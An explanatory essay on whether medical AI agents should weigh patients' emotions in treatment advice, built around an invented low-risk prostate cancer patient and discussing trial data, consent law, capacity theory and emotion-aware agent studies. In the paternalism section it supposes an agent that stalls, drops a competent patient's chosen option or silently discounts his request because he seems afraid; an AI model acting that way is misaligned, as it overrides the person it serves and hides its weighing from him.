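# Should AI agents weigh patients' emotions in treatment choices, and who decides?

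## What it means for an AI agent to weigh a patient's emotions

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools or talking with people, with limited human direction at each step. In medicine, an agent might read a patient's record, explain treatment options, book a scan and message the clinic. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) describes a field that still consists mostly of plans and exploratory studies, though some of its systems ask patients what they prefer or obtain their consent to a test or treatment. Patients bring fear, confusion and distress to these conversations, and some developers build agents that try to detect and respond to those states. This raises the questions of whether a patient's emotions should affect an agent's advice, its tone or neither, and who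 has the authority to decide that and to choose the treatment.

Alan, an invented patient, is 62. A blood test showed a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that often increases with prostate cancer, and a biopsy then found a small tumour of the least aggressive grade. His urologist calls it low-risk. His appointment to discuss treatment is ten days away, and his hospital offers him an AI agent that can see his record, answer questions and send messages to the clinic. At two in the morning he types to the agent that he can't sleep and wants the thing out of him, and asks what to do.

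He has three options. Active surveillance means leaving the tumour untreated and checking it with repeated PSA tests, examinations, biopsies and sometimes MRI scans, with treatment available if it progresses. Surgery removes the prostate. Radiotherapy destroys the cancer with radiation. The best comparison of the three comes from ProtecT, a British trial in which Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,643 men with localised prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy and followed them for a median of 15 years. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) presents the same men's own reports of side effects.

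| Outcome in ProtecT | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer, 15 years | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Spread to other parts of the body, 15 years | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Daily pads for leaking urine, years 7 to 12 | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Erections firm enough for intercourse, year 7 | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Faecal leakage, year 12 | 6% | 6% | 12% |

Treatment halved the rate of spread but made no clear difference to deaths. The monitoring column includes some side effects of treatment, because 59% of the monitored men had had surgery or radiotherapy by year 12. Alan's fear has some basis. About half of the 104 men whose cancer spread were first diagnosed with the lowest grade of tumour, which Hamdy and colleagues take as a sign of how much the tests of the time missed. Clinicians now have better scans and more precise biopsies.

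A decision is preference-sensitive when the options are all medically reasonable and the best one depends on the patient's values. *Cross-cultural differences in men on active surveillance’ anxiety*, a comparison of Italian and Dutch patients, puts the treatment of localised prostate cancer in this class. This is compatible with the American Urological Association's guideline *Clinically Localized Prostate Cancer* (2026), which strongly recommends surveillance as the preferred option for low-risk disease, because a default can be wrong for a particular patient. A man can understand the facts and still accept a higher chance of leaking urine in return for a lower chance of spread.

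For decisions like this, ethicists and guideline writers favour shared decision-making, in which the clinician presents the evidence, the patient says what matters to him, and they choose together. *AI and shared decision-making* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor drawn to the option with the longest life expectancy and a patient who would prefer a shorter life of better quality. The review lists failure to consider patients' preferences among the main risks of using AI in this process.

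### Four uses of a patient's fear

If the agent's software classifies Alan as frightened, the agent could change its tone and pace, ask him about the fear, alert a clinician, or change what it recommends. Someone can support any one of these responses and oppose the others.

A change of tone is meant to leave the advice unchanged. The agent might write shorter messages, mention the low death rate before the side effects, and tell Alan that he need not decide tonight. That reassurance is true, as Hamdy and colleagues conclude that men with a new diagnosis can take their time. But tone is harder to separate from advice than it seems. In *Impact of diagnostic labels and management benefit to harms information*, Bell, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) asked 1,340 Australian men aged 50 or over, none with a history of prostate cancer, to imagine a low-risk diagnosis and pick a treatment. Surgery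 or radiotherapy was chosen by 16.5% of the men who read "low-risk prostate cancer" and a bare description of the options, and by 7.3% of those who read "low-risk prostate neoplasm" and saw charts of the risks. Changing only the label had a smaller effect, which could be due to chance, and the men rated their anxiety at about 5 out of 10 with either label. Although these were healthy men imagining a diagnosis, a designer who replaced "cancer" with "neoplasm" to calm Alan might also change what he chooses.

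Asking about Alan's fear means finding out whether he is afraid of dying, of the operation, or of a bad test result that nobody notices in time. Taylor, Luta and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological predictors of delayed active treatment following active surveillance*, studied 601 Californian men who had spent at least a year on surveillance for low-risk cancer. Over the following year 86 of them switched to treatment, 27 without any sign that the cancer had progressed. The men who switched did not score significantly higher than the men who stayed on general anxiety or on a five-question scale of worry about prostate cancer. But one question on that scale asked about worry that a change in their condition would go undetected, and men who had this worry switched at 1.67 times the rate of the others. Men who thought it very important to have the tumour out switched at 2.18 times the rate of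 the others.

That is one question out of five, so the result may be partly due to chance, and the study was observational. I still expect an agent to learn more from Alan's answer to a plain question than from an anxiety score. A man who fears that a change will be missed might be content with more frequent tests.

The agent could alert a person, for example by messaging the urology nurse that Alan is awake, frightened and asking for surgery. If he had written that he wanted to end his life, the case for an alert would be clear. Ordinary fear is a harder case, since he may have confided in the agent precisely because it was not his doctor. Ranisch and Salloch distinguish systems in which a human takes part in the decisions from systems that a human only supervises. In the second kind, an alert may be the only way a clinician hears about Alan's state before the appointment.

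A patient's emotions could also change what the agent recommends. Suppose it would recommend surveillance to a calm man with Alan's results. It might recommend surgery to Alan because it counts years of dread as a harm of surveillance for him. Or it might give his request for surgery less weight because he is frightened. Which of these is right, if either is, depends on whether fear distorts a choice or expresses what the person cares about, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about that.

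There is little evidence that surgery would at least cure the dread. *Prognostic factors for mental wellbeing in prostate cancer*, a systematic review of nine studies with 3,959 patients, reports no difference in anxiety between men on surveillance and men who had treatment, with very low certainty. It also reports, with high certainty, that anxiety falls with time after diagnosis. In *Impact of active surveillance for prostate cancer on the risk of depression*, a French survey, 34.3% of men on surveillance reported anxiety, against 28.6% after surgery and 31.6% after radiotherapy, but the differences were not statistically significant. The most frightened men may have avoided surveillance from the start, which weakens studies like these. The ProtecT trial avoided this problem by assigning treatment at random, and found no difference in overall mental health between the groups at six years,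 though that average may not apply to Alan.

### Fear, its expression and a machine's inference

An emotion is a state a person is in. Alan feels his fear, it is about something, and it pushes him towards some actions and away from others. An expression of emotion is whatever other people or machines can observe of it, such as his words, voice, face or the hour at which he types. An inference about emotion is a conclusion a system draws from the expression, such as the label "fear" with a probability attached. Engineers call making this inference affect recognition, and its accuracy is disputed. The agent has access to Alan's fear only through the inference.

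A person can feel an emotion without showing it. Gerke and Simon (2025), in *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences*, discuss a fictional patient, XY, who wants to ask a new doctor whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some symptoms, and who has therefore declined to let an AI tool record the visit. An assistant remarks that most patients consent, and the doctor asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in, and later says no when the doctor asks if there are any other questions. An AI system working from that recording would probably conclude that XY had nothing more to ask.

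People can also express more emotion than they feel, as when someone writes that they are scared to death about a trip to the dentist. Even when a system labels an emotion correctly, the label can mislead because it leaves out what the emotion is about. The label "fear" would fit Alan whether he dreads dying of cancer, which is a reason to consider treatment, or incontinence, which is a reason to avoid surgery.

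### Consent and the duty to disclose

Alan has to consent before anyone operates on him. Informed consent is agreement to treatment by a person who has the capacity to decide, knows the material facts and chooses voluntarily. XY's agreement to the recording may not have been voluntary. Gerke and Simon suggest that a patient may consent out of fear that the doctor will think them difficult. They also distinguish consent as an ethical practice from consent as a legal doctrine, which tends to require less. In the United States, they write, the legal doctrine generally does not require a doctor to disclose that AI helped to form a recommendation.

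English law used to leave it largely to doctors to decide which facts were material. Under the Bolam test, a doctor was not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supported what the doctor did. In 1985 the House of Lords applied the test, with some qualifications, to the disclosure of risks. The UK Supreme Court abandoned it for that purpose in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a Scottish appeal whose principles also hold in England.

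Mrs Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth. She had told her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, more than once that she was anxious about delivering vaginally. Dr McLellan did not mention the risk. She generally kept it from her patients, because she believed that women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did stick, and loss of oxygen caused a catastrophic injury.

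The court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure the patient knows of any material risks in the recommended treatment, and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. A patient's fear is relevant to the second test because it can show the doctor that a risk matters to that patient. The judges called expressions of concern "plainly relevant" and cited an Australian case in which a patient who was already blind in one eye had asked anxiously about the risks of a treatment that could blind the other. So when Alan says he is afraid of the cancer spreading, his doctor has more to tell him, including the 9.4%.

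A patient's fear can justify telling them less about the risks in only two cases. If Alan says he would rather not hear the risks, his doctor may leave them out. A doctor may also withhold a risk if they reasonably believe that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient's health, but the court warned against using this exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor thinks unwise. The judgment still allows doctors to adjust their tone and pace. It describes the doctor's role as a dialogue, and bombarding a patient with technical information does not fulfil the duty.

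### Capacity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* divides capacity into four abilities. Alan shows understanding if he can explain the three options and roughly what each involves. He shows appreciation if he grasps that the figures apply to him and that his own life and future are at stake. He shows reasoning if he can reach a decision by weighing, for example, a risk of leaking urine against a risk of spread. The fourth ability is communicating a choice by some means, which a patient may be unable to do after a severe stroke even with a clear mind. Some theorists add a reasonably stable set of values, since nobody can weigh risks without caring about some outcomes more than others.

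A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. Alan could have it for this choice but not for another, or lack it tonight and have it next week. An assessor may think of capacity in degrees but has to decide whether the person has it. In many Western jurisdictions, the law presumes that an adult does. Choosing against medical advice does not show that a person lacks capacity, so Alan's wish for surgery is not evidence that he lacks it, even though a guideline recommends surveillance over surgery. Panic would be evidence if it left him unable to understand what the figures mean.

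### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism interferes with a choice only when the person is not adequately informed or is not choosing voluntarily. Hard paternalism overrides a competent choice for the person's own good. Suppose Alan asks for surgery because he believes the tumour will kill him within a year. An agent that holds back his request until he has seen the ProtecT figures is practising soft paternalism. If he knows the figures and still wants surgery because he can't bear to live with a cancer inside him, an agent that keeps stalling or drops surgery from his list of options is practising hard paternalism. Dr McLellan's silence was closer to hard paternalism, because she withheld information when she disagreed with what her patients would choose if they had it.

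Giving advice is different, and Alan did ask what to do. Giorgetti and colleagues describe research on patients who want firm, compassionate direction from a doctor and may end up more in control as a result. Under guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, a doctor may recommend the option he or she thinks best but must not pressure the patient to accept it. The court relied on this guidance in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*.

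## Three answers: count emotions in the advice, adapt only the tone, or do not read them

If an agent may advise Alan at all, its designers have to decide what it does with his fear. It could base its recommendation partly on the fear, as evidence about which treatment suits him. It could recommend the same treatment it would to a calm man, but in gentler words. Or it could respond only to what he chooses to tell it, without trying to infer what he feels. Ethicists who write about consent make most of the case for counting the fear. Engineers defend changing only the tone, and researchers who study how monitoring technology affects people raise most of the objections to reading emotions at all.

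### Counting emotions in the advice

The case for letting emotions affect the advice runs like this:

1. When several options are medically reasonable, the best one depends on what the patient values.
2. A patient's emotions are a source of knowledge about what the patient values.
3. Advice that leaves out such knowledge will fit the patient badly.
4. An AI agent can get this knowledge from a patient's emotions, well enough to improve its advice.
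5. So an agent should let a patient's emotions affect what it recommends.

The premise that emotions are a source of knowledge comes from a debate about human patients. In *Emotion and Value in the Evaluation of Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2016) collected the arguments for considering emotions when doctors assess whether a patient is competent to decide. Defenders argue that emotions help people understand what things mean to them personally, form and keep track of goals, and make choices that match their values. They often cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio's descriptions of patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. These patients have their full intellectual abilities but make disastrous decisions in everyday life because they can't use emotional cues.

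Some of these ethicists think a patient can't fully appreciate a treatment without feeling something about it. Alan might know what share of men wear pads years after surgery without having imagined a working day as one of them. His dread of living with an untreated tumour could be a preview of life on surveillance. A man who felt nothing would lack even that preview, though it may be a poor one, since anxiety has been found to fall with time after diagnosis.

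*Shame, health literacy and consent* (2023) also calls emotions "a recognisable and important source" of the values behind medical decisions. *The ability to value* (2024) describes critics who think the four-abilities account of capacity misses problems connected to a patient's values or emotions. The philosopher Louis Charland makes a similar complaint about a standard competence test in *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, though he describes the argument as entirely theoretical.

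All of these writers were discussing human competence, and they wanted to change how doctors assess it. Extending their case to machines depends on the further premise that an agent can get the knowledge too. In the original argument, the person who uses the emotion is the person who feels it. Alan can ask himself what he is afraid of, while the agent has only a few typed sentences and the time of night to infer it from.

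An agent also lacks the knowledge a family doctor may have of how a patient usually makes decisions. Hermann and colleagues report the view that this usual way of deciding matters more than how emotional the patient is compared with other people. A doctor who has known an intuitive patient for years can notice that she has suddenly become cold and calculating, and worry about it. An agent meeting Alan for the first time can't tell whether he always decides this way.

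A defender could answer that the agent can ask instead of guessing. If Alan explains that he can't bear the thought of a cancer inside him, the agent learns something about his values without any affect recognition. The premise is much more plausible in this form. But the agent would still have to act on what it learned, and *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) reports that language models acknowledge patients' stated values far more reliably than they adjust their recommendations.

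The argument also doesn't determine how much an emotion should count. If the agent accepts that dread is a real harm of surveillance for Alan, it must still weigh that dread against a higher chance of incontinence, and the premises provide no way to compare the two. Doctors face the same difficulty, but they can leave the weighing to the patient, whereas an agent that adjusts its recommendation without telling Alan does the weighing for him.

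Emotions can also hinder knowledge. Hermann and colleagues describe a patient who can't stop crying after a serious diagnosis and can't concentrate or retain what she hears. Anyone who wants to count emotions in the advice needs a way to tell her state from Alan's.

### Adapting only the tone

Nasonov, Glazkov and colleagues (2026), in *EmoMed*, describe a medical agent that detects a user's emotion and changes how it writes. Their reasons for doing this amount to the following argument:

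1. Anxiety, confusion and urgency affect how patients perceive risk, whether they follow advice and how far they trust it.
2. Patients find answers clearer and more supportive when the answers adapt to these states.
3. An agent can change its style without changing the medical content.
4. Adaptation is acceptable only if facts and safety do not suffer.
5. So emotion should shape the delivery of advice and leave the advice alone.

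Nasonov and colleagues write that "style control must never degrade factuality or safety". An agent can follow that rule only if style can be separated from content, so this is the most important premise.

There is some evidence that delivery matters. *More than Decision Support* (2026) studied diaries that patients kept while using language models during their care, and found that the models were important as emotional supporters. But some participants found the sympathy formulaic and trusted the model less for it. One complained of a model that "just repeats the same lines to everyone". A few thought the breadth of the information made them more anxious. So an agent that adapts its tone badly may do worse than one that speaks plainly.

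EmoMed works in two steps. First, it sends the user's typed question, and an image if they attach one, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with an instruction to return one word for the user's main emotion, such as "anxious" or "hopeful". If GPT-4o returns something that isn't an emotion, the software treats the user as neutral.

The word then goes into the prompt for the model that writes the reply, along with instructions to avoid diagnosing, admit uncertainty, recommend professional care for serious concerns and adjust its tone to the emotion. The model can search the web or a medical database up to five times per question. In its reply, it acknowledges the user's concern, restates it, gives the medical context without alarm and suggests what to do.

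One model writes the tone and the content together, with the emotion label in its input. The only separation between the two is an instruction. A stricter design would have the agent draft its advice before receiving the emotion label, then reword the draft and check that the advice had not changed.

Nasonov and colleagues ran seven models with the emotion instructions and again without them. GPT-4o graded the replies. These are the results on text questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

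| Model | Empathy, without → with emotion | Factual accuracy, without → with emotion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.32 → 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.61 → 0.90 | 0.39 → 0.39 |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.24 → 0.24 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 → 0.94 | 0.56 → 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.51 → 0.82 | 0.32 → 0.56 |
| Grok-4 Fast | 0.84 → 0.96 | 0.28 → 0.37 |

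Empathy scores rose for every model. Accuracy rose for three, stayed the same for three and fell by 0.08 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a second set of questions, about pathology images, Gemini's accuracy fell by about 0.10, and Qwen3 VL and Grok-4 Fast each lost about 0.05.

Nasonov and colleagues conclude that the agent became more empathetic without becoming less accurate. That is a fair reading of the averages on text, but the large changes in accuracy, including the improvements, cast doubt on the idea that style can be separated from content. Instructions about emotion raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy from 0.32 to 0.56, so either they changed the content of its answers or the test was too small to measure accuracy well. The published scores for Claude and Gemini fit a test of only 25 questions, in which case Gemini's fall on text amounts to two answers. GPT-4o both labelled the emotions and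 graded the replies, which makes the results less reliable. The models tested are also weaker than the best ones now available, so the figures may not apply to those.

Nasonov and colleagues also showed people pairs of replies without telling them which reply was emotion-aware. Of 44 participants, aged 19 to 37, 34 preferred the emotion-aware one. (The paper's methods section lists 48 participants.) Nobody had to choose a treatment, and the study did not measure whether the emotion-aware replies would have changed a choice.

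*DischargeSim* (2025) offers better evidence that models can change their tone without changing the facts. It tests models in simulated conversations with patients who are leaving hospital and act anxious, neutral or deflective. The models adapted their tone and conversational strategy to the patient's manner, while their factual accuracy and completeness stayed fairly stable. Within one family of models, the larger ones reacted less to the patient's emotional style than the smaller ones.

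In *RECAP*, Srinivasan, Dineen and colleagues (2025) tried to make the emotional reasoning visible with a sequence of prompts that has existing models write out five stages. Their example is an invented patient who is sick from chemotherapy, is scared that things won't get better and doesn't know what to tell their sons.

The model first summarises the situation. It then names three psychological factors, in this case low control over the illness, moderate support from family and high uncertainty about the outcome. Next it lists five to seven emotions the patient might have and rates how likely each one is. It rates anxiety, fear and feeling overwhelmed at 0.95 each, guilt at 0.75 and hope at 0.25. It writes the reply last.

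A clinician can read and correct each stage. In the example, the model's summary leaves out the sons, which anyone checking it could notice. EmoMed's single word gives a clinician much less to check. RECAP's factors can also record something about the source of an emotion, since the model may write "financial strain" for one patient and "parental responsibility" for another. For Alan, that might distinguish a fear of dying from a fear that nobody will notice a change in time.

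Two oncology research fellows rated RECAP's replies to 25 invented scenarios without knowing which method had produced them. RECAP averaged 3.41 out of 5, while three simpler prompts averaged between 2.93 and 2.95. RECAP beat each simpler prompt in 76% to 88% of scenarios. However, the fellows' scores agreed barely more than they would by chance (weighted kappa 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). In three-turn conversations, RECAP's lead over the plain model was smaller, at 3.77 to 3.71.

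RECAP also had the problem that EmoMed's rule is meant to prevent. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, it raised overall quality but lowered accuracy at all three model sizes. This makes it hard to assume that a kinder answer will otherwise be the same. Srinivasan and colleagues think the models put emotional fit ahead of literal precision, and they suggest having the models check and revise their answers. They also warn against using RECAP in triage, in emergencies or where a patient may be at risk of self-harm, because a soothing reply can weaken an urgent message.

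Factual accuracy is a weak test of whether advice has changed. An agent could begin by telling Alan either that few men on monitoring die of prostate cancer or that their cancers spread about twice as often as after surgery. A grader would mark both statements as accurate, but a frightened man might choose differently depending on which he read first. Defending the tone-only answer properly would require showing that patients who receive the adapted version make the same choices as patients who receive the plain one, or at least equally well-informed ones. Neither EmoMed nor RECAP measured that.

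### Not reading emotions at all

Opponents of emotion inference in care start from the position that patients are in:

1. Patients depend on the people and institutions that treat them.
2. So they can't easily refuse a system that infers their emotions, and they may not notice it.
3. Other people can use an inferred emotion to influence a patient or to override the patient's own account.
4. Exceptions that allow the practice for good medical reasons tend to become normal practice.
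5. So agents should not infer patients' emotions, even for good ends.

The fictional patient XY, who gave in to an unwanted recording, shows why patients can find it hard to refuse. A man who has just learned he has cancer may be even less willing to seem difficult, particularly if the hospital offers the agent as the quickest way to get an answer.

*From Regulation to Support* (2025), a review of technologies that try to change people's emotions in care, reports that users often associate emotion recognition with a loss of autonomy and control, while developers tend to focus on accuracy. *Emotion AI Use in U.S. Mental Healthcare: Potentially Unjust and Techno-Solutionist* (2024) analysed written answers from 395 US adults about such systems. "Techno-solutionist" means treating a social problem as if it only needed a technical fix.

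Patent applications offer evidence of what developers might do with emotion data. *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary* (Karizat, Vinson and colleagues, 2024) examines 58 US applications for systems that monitor emotions or mental health. The inventors often present patients' own reports as a source of error that their systems would correct. In one application, they promise to remove the "inevitable bias" of a patient's recollection, and in another they describe mentally ill patients as possibly unreliable.

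The proposed uses go well beyond adjusting tone. One application describes software that uses a person's emotions to identify a helpful drug, then sends the drug's name to a pharmacy to fill the prescription or to a health professional to check. Another proposes giving trace amounts of a drug, such as an antipsychotic, to people the system identifies as at risk of mental illness. In a third, a relative can press a button to improve an older person's mood. Karizat and colleagues argue that these designs treat patients as passive recipients of care, while software, doctors or relatives decide what they should feel and how to make them feel it.

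These inventors also want emotions to affect treatment. But the ethicists value an emotion because it is the patient's own knowledge of what he cares about, while many of the applications use emotion data in place of what the patient says. If Alan said calmly that he wanted surveillance and the software detected fear in his voice, the ethicists' argument would give a doctor reason to ask him about it. A system like those in the applications might act on the software's reading instead.

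The patent study is limited as evidence about practice. Inventors write applications broadly to claim as many uses as possible, and US law doesn't require them to show that the system works or to discuss its harms. Some of these applications may never become patents, let alone products. They also concern mental health, a field with a long history of doubting patients' accounts, and the inventors of an agent for men with prostate cancer might think differently. The study shows what some inventors hope to do, which is a reason to worry about where emotion data would go, but it doesn't show that permitted uses grow into forbidden ones.

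Karizat and colleagues also object to systems that work perfectly. If an agent correctly detects that Alan is terrified and tells his doctor, he can no longer choose whether the doctor knows. Improving the technology wouldn't resolve this objection, but asking his permission might.

One reply is that doctors and nurses read patients' emotions all the time, and patients generally want them to. Opponents answer that a clinician does this for a limited time, in a relationship where the patient can see who is watching and hold that person to account. A machine can do it continuously, for thousands of patients, without their noticing. This describes some systems fairly, but it is less fair to an agent that records its inferences and shows them to the patient, which is more than most doctors do. RECAP's visible stages would help with this, but they don't make it easier for a patient to refuse.

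A ban would also block tools that may help patients in ways nothing else can, such as those that support autism diagnosis or help prevent crises in severe depression. Many opponents of emotion reading would allow these tools if the developer could show that no less intrusive method worked as well and if patients could refuse without losing care.

The argument for a ban therefore depends on its premise about exceptions. If hospitals can keep exceptions narrow, the other premises justify strict conditions on emotion inference but not a ban. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and education but allows it for medical and safety purposes. Opponents object that the law permits the practice where people are most dependent, and that hospitals might stretch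 "medical" to cover whatever is convenient for them. This shows how exceptions could spread, but it isn't evidence that they have.

A ban is also hard to define for an agent that works through text. Developers can switch off a camera that classifies faces, but a language model responds to all the words in a message, including "I can't sleep", and the results of *DischargeSim* suggest that models routinely change their manner with anxious patients. A workable rule would have to cover what developers add to this behaviour. It could forbid an agent from labelling Alan's emotion, storing the label, sending it to anyone or using it to choose a treatment, but still let it reply decently when he writes that he is scared.

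### Where the answers part

These answers can overlap. The first two are about what a patient's feelings may change, while the third, which objects to inferring emotions, is about how an agent may learn of them. An agent could ask Alan what frightens him and let his answer affect its recommendation without inferring anything. It could also write kindly to everyone without knowing anyone's emotions.

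The case for counting emotions depends heavily on whether Alan's fear reflects what he cares about or stops him from acting on it. Even if the fear does reflect his values, the agent has to identify both the emotion and what it is about. Direct questions might do this better than inference, and if so, there would be little reason to accept the risks of affect recognition. The tone-only view depends on whether a gentler version of the same information leads patients to different treatments, which researchers could test in a trial. The case for a ban would be weaker if hospitals turned out to be good at using emotion data only for the purposes for which they collected it.

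Even if everyone agreed on these facts, they could still disagree on other questions, such as whether it wrongs a patient to infer something true about him that he chose not to disclose. Karizat and colleagues think people should have authority over information about their own emotions. A defender of emotion-aware agents could reply that someone who types a frightened message to a medical service has already invited a response to the fear.

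People also disagree about how far an adviser may go in weighing someone else's feelings. Alan might welcome an agent that took his dread seriously and recommended surgery, but resent one that decided, without telling him, how much weight to give it. If the agent shows him its reasoning, he can at least object. A patient who can no longer speak for himself cannot object, and an agent acting as his proxy could not ask him what he feels.

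## Whether emotions distort a patient's choice or express it

When Alan writes that he wants the tumour out, fear may be distorting his judgement, but it may also be part of that judgement, because it reflects how badly he would live with an untreated cancer. Philosophers and psychiatrists have argued about this distinction for nearly thirty years, mostly by asking what a patient must be able to do before others have to respect his decision.

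### Charland's argument and Appelbaum's reply

In 1998 Louis Charland argued that competence requires emotion, which the usual tests of competence leave out. His example was the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study, an American project that measured how well patients understand, appreciate and reason about treatment. Many theorists take appreciation to mean believing that the medical facts apply to oneself, but Charland thought it also has an emotional part, because a patient can't grasp what a diagnosis means for his life without seeing that it threatens things he cares about, and caring requires feelings. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charland and Jennifer Hawkins write that a creature with no emotion would have no basis for making decisions.

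If Charland is right, a man who recites the ProtecT figures accurately but feels nothing may be less able to choose a treatment than one who cries while reciting them.

In *Ought we to require emotional capacity as part of decisional competence?*, Appelbaum (1998) replied to Charland and defended the approach he had helped to develop. He thought Charland's own account was still too cognitive, and that a better case for including emotion would start from the ways feelings help people process information. He did not rule out a change, but he wanted someone to show first that assessing emotional capacity was feasible and useful.

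Appelbaum is cautious because someone else decides for people who fail the test, which he regards as the most profound infringement of a citizen's rights. He therefore wants criteria that all but a tiny percentage of people meet. A test that required the right amount of feeling might fail stoical or distraught people who would have chosen well.

Charland could be right about what full appreciation involves even if Appelbaum is right that the law should demand less. Appelbaum's argument is also a weak objection to an adviser who only pays attention to emotion, since asking Alan what frightens him doesn't take the decision away from him. It does count against an agent that gives Alan's request less weight because he sounds afraid, since that agent would be treating him as less than competent without having assessed him.

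### How a feeling might undermine a choice

Hermann and colleagues sorted the arguments that followed into procedural and substantive ones. Procedural arguments are criticisms of how a patient reached a decision, whatever the decision was, while substantive arguments are judgments of the patient's reasons.

The procedural arguments include complaints that a patient feels too little or too much, or suddenly decides in a way that is unlike them. Another is that a mood can replace a person's preferences. A severely depressed man may want things he would never want when well, so his choice may not seem his own. This is harder to say of someone who has been depressed for twenty years, because the changed preferences may have become part of who he is. An impulse can also override a considered wish, as when a patient wants a treatment and knows its benefits, but panics and flees at the sight of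 the needle.

Emotions can also undermine a choice by making a belief hard to change. The philosopher and psychiatrist Jodi Halpern describes patients who, after a shock, become certain that their future is hopeless. They can't imagine feeling differently, they don't realise that their certainty comes from their present emotional state, and evidence doesn't change their minds.

A critic who judges the content of a patient's reasons would also ask whether some feelings are acceptable reasons at all. Suppose a patient refuses life-saving treatment because she feels worthless. A doctor who rejects that reason may be protecting her from an illness or imposing his own view of what makes life worth living. Halpern would respect a depressed patient's choice as long as she could still think and respond to evidence.

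The needle case shows that these arguments are hard to turn into a test. One assessor could say that panic defeats what the patient really wants, another that it stops him thinking, and a third that fear of a needle is too poor a reason to refuse treatment. Hermann and colleagues find all three explanations plausible and conclude that any rule about emotions would need an indefinite number of exceptions. They also doubt that anyone can measure emotional processing the way psychologists measure memory or comprehension. An assessor can check whether Alan remembers the risk of spread, but there is no correct amount of dread for him to feel about it. Hermann and colleagues think assessors need empathy and knowledge of the whole person, and recommend judging case by case.

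So by 2016 nobody had met Appelbaum's condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a deeper obstacle is that nobody has a principled way to separate good emotional influences from bad ones without judging the choice itself. People tend to blame emotion when they dislike what a patient decides. In one much-discussed case, a severely depressed woman refuses electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), in which doctors pass a current through the brain to cause a brief seizure. She is terrified of it, although it has helped her before. Her refusal follows logically from what she cares about most at that moment, so anyone who calls her incompetent has to appeal to the harm the refusal will do her.

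Two recent proposals try to avoid this problem. Hawkins (2023), in *Affect, Values and Problems Assessing Decision-Making Capacity*, describes Donna, an artist with diabetes who has just lost her second leg, an operation she accepted calmly. Then her husband tells her in the hospital that he is leaving her, and she refuses antibiotics and all other treatment except comfort care. A psychiatrist finds that she has all four abilities, and she dies of an infection. Hawkins would call a patient like Donna incompetent if there is good evidence that she is making a serious mistake by the standard of her own interests, and if she also has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Hawkins wants several trained people to agree on this judgment, and asks for further research before anyone adopts the test.

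In Hawkins's test, a serious mistake means irrevocably choosing something much worse for oneself than an available alternative. Alan would pass easily because surgery is one of his medically reasonable options.

Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, argues that a person chooses autonomously only if he is able to resist the influence of any given emotion or desire on the choice. This test does not depend on the outcome. Gough is thinking of some people with anorexia, whose desire to lose weight has grown so powerful that they revise their other wishes to fit it, including the wish to live. They may endorse the desire sincerely, so a test that looks for inner conflict will miss the problem. For Alan, the question would be whether he could choose surveillance if he came to think it was better. This is hard to find out, because a man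 who acts on his fear looks much the same from outside whether or not he could have resisted it.

### Depression and capacity

Much of the measured evidence on emotion and capacity comes from psychiatric patients with depression. Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013), in *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, reviewed 17 publications. These are the main results on consent to treatment:

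| Patients | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92 inpatients with depression (MacArthur study) | Scores for understanding, appreciation and reasoning | 23.9% had an impairment in at least one ability |
| 35 inpatients with depression | Scores for the same abilities, with several different cut-offs | 2.9% to 20% had an impairment |
| The same 35 inpatients | Doctor's unstructured judgement | 2.9% (one patient) lacked capacity |
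| 96 inpatients referred for ECT, most of them with depression | Doctor's unstructured judgement | 21.9% lacked capacity |
| 67 inpatients with depression | Clinical judgement guided by a structured interview | 31% lacked capacity |

In the MacArthur study, 12.0% of the depressed patients had impaired appreciation, 7.6% impaired reasoning and 5.4% impaired understanding. This gives some support to Charland, who expected emotion to matter for appreciation. But a patient with one impaired ability may still have capacity, and most of these patients did well on every measure.

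The wide range of results could reflect real differences between the patients, but Hindmarch and colleagues suspect a weakness in the tests. American courts developed the idea of appreciation largely in cases about people with schizophrenia who refused antipsychotic drugs, and the standard interview is better at detecting delusions than hopelessness. A depressed patient's reasons can sound like what anyone would think in the same position. In a study of 40 severely depressed inpatients referred for ECT, even the 11 with psychotic symptoms scored at least half marks on appreciation. Critics of the test take a result like this as proof that it misses something, while defenders take it as proof that depressed people can usually decide. Researchers have no independent measure of capacity to settle the matter.

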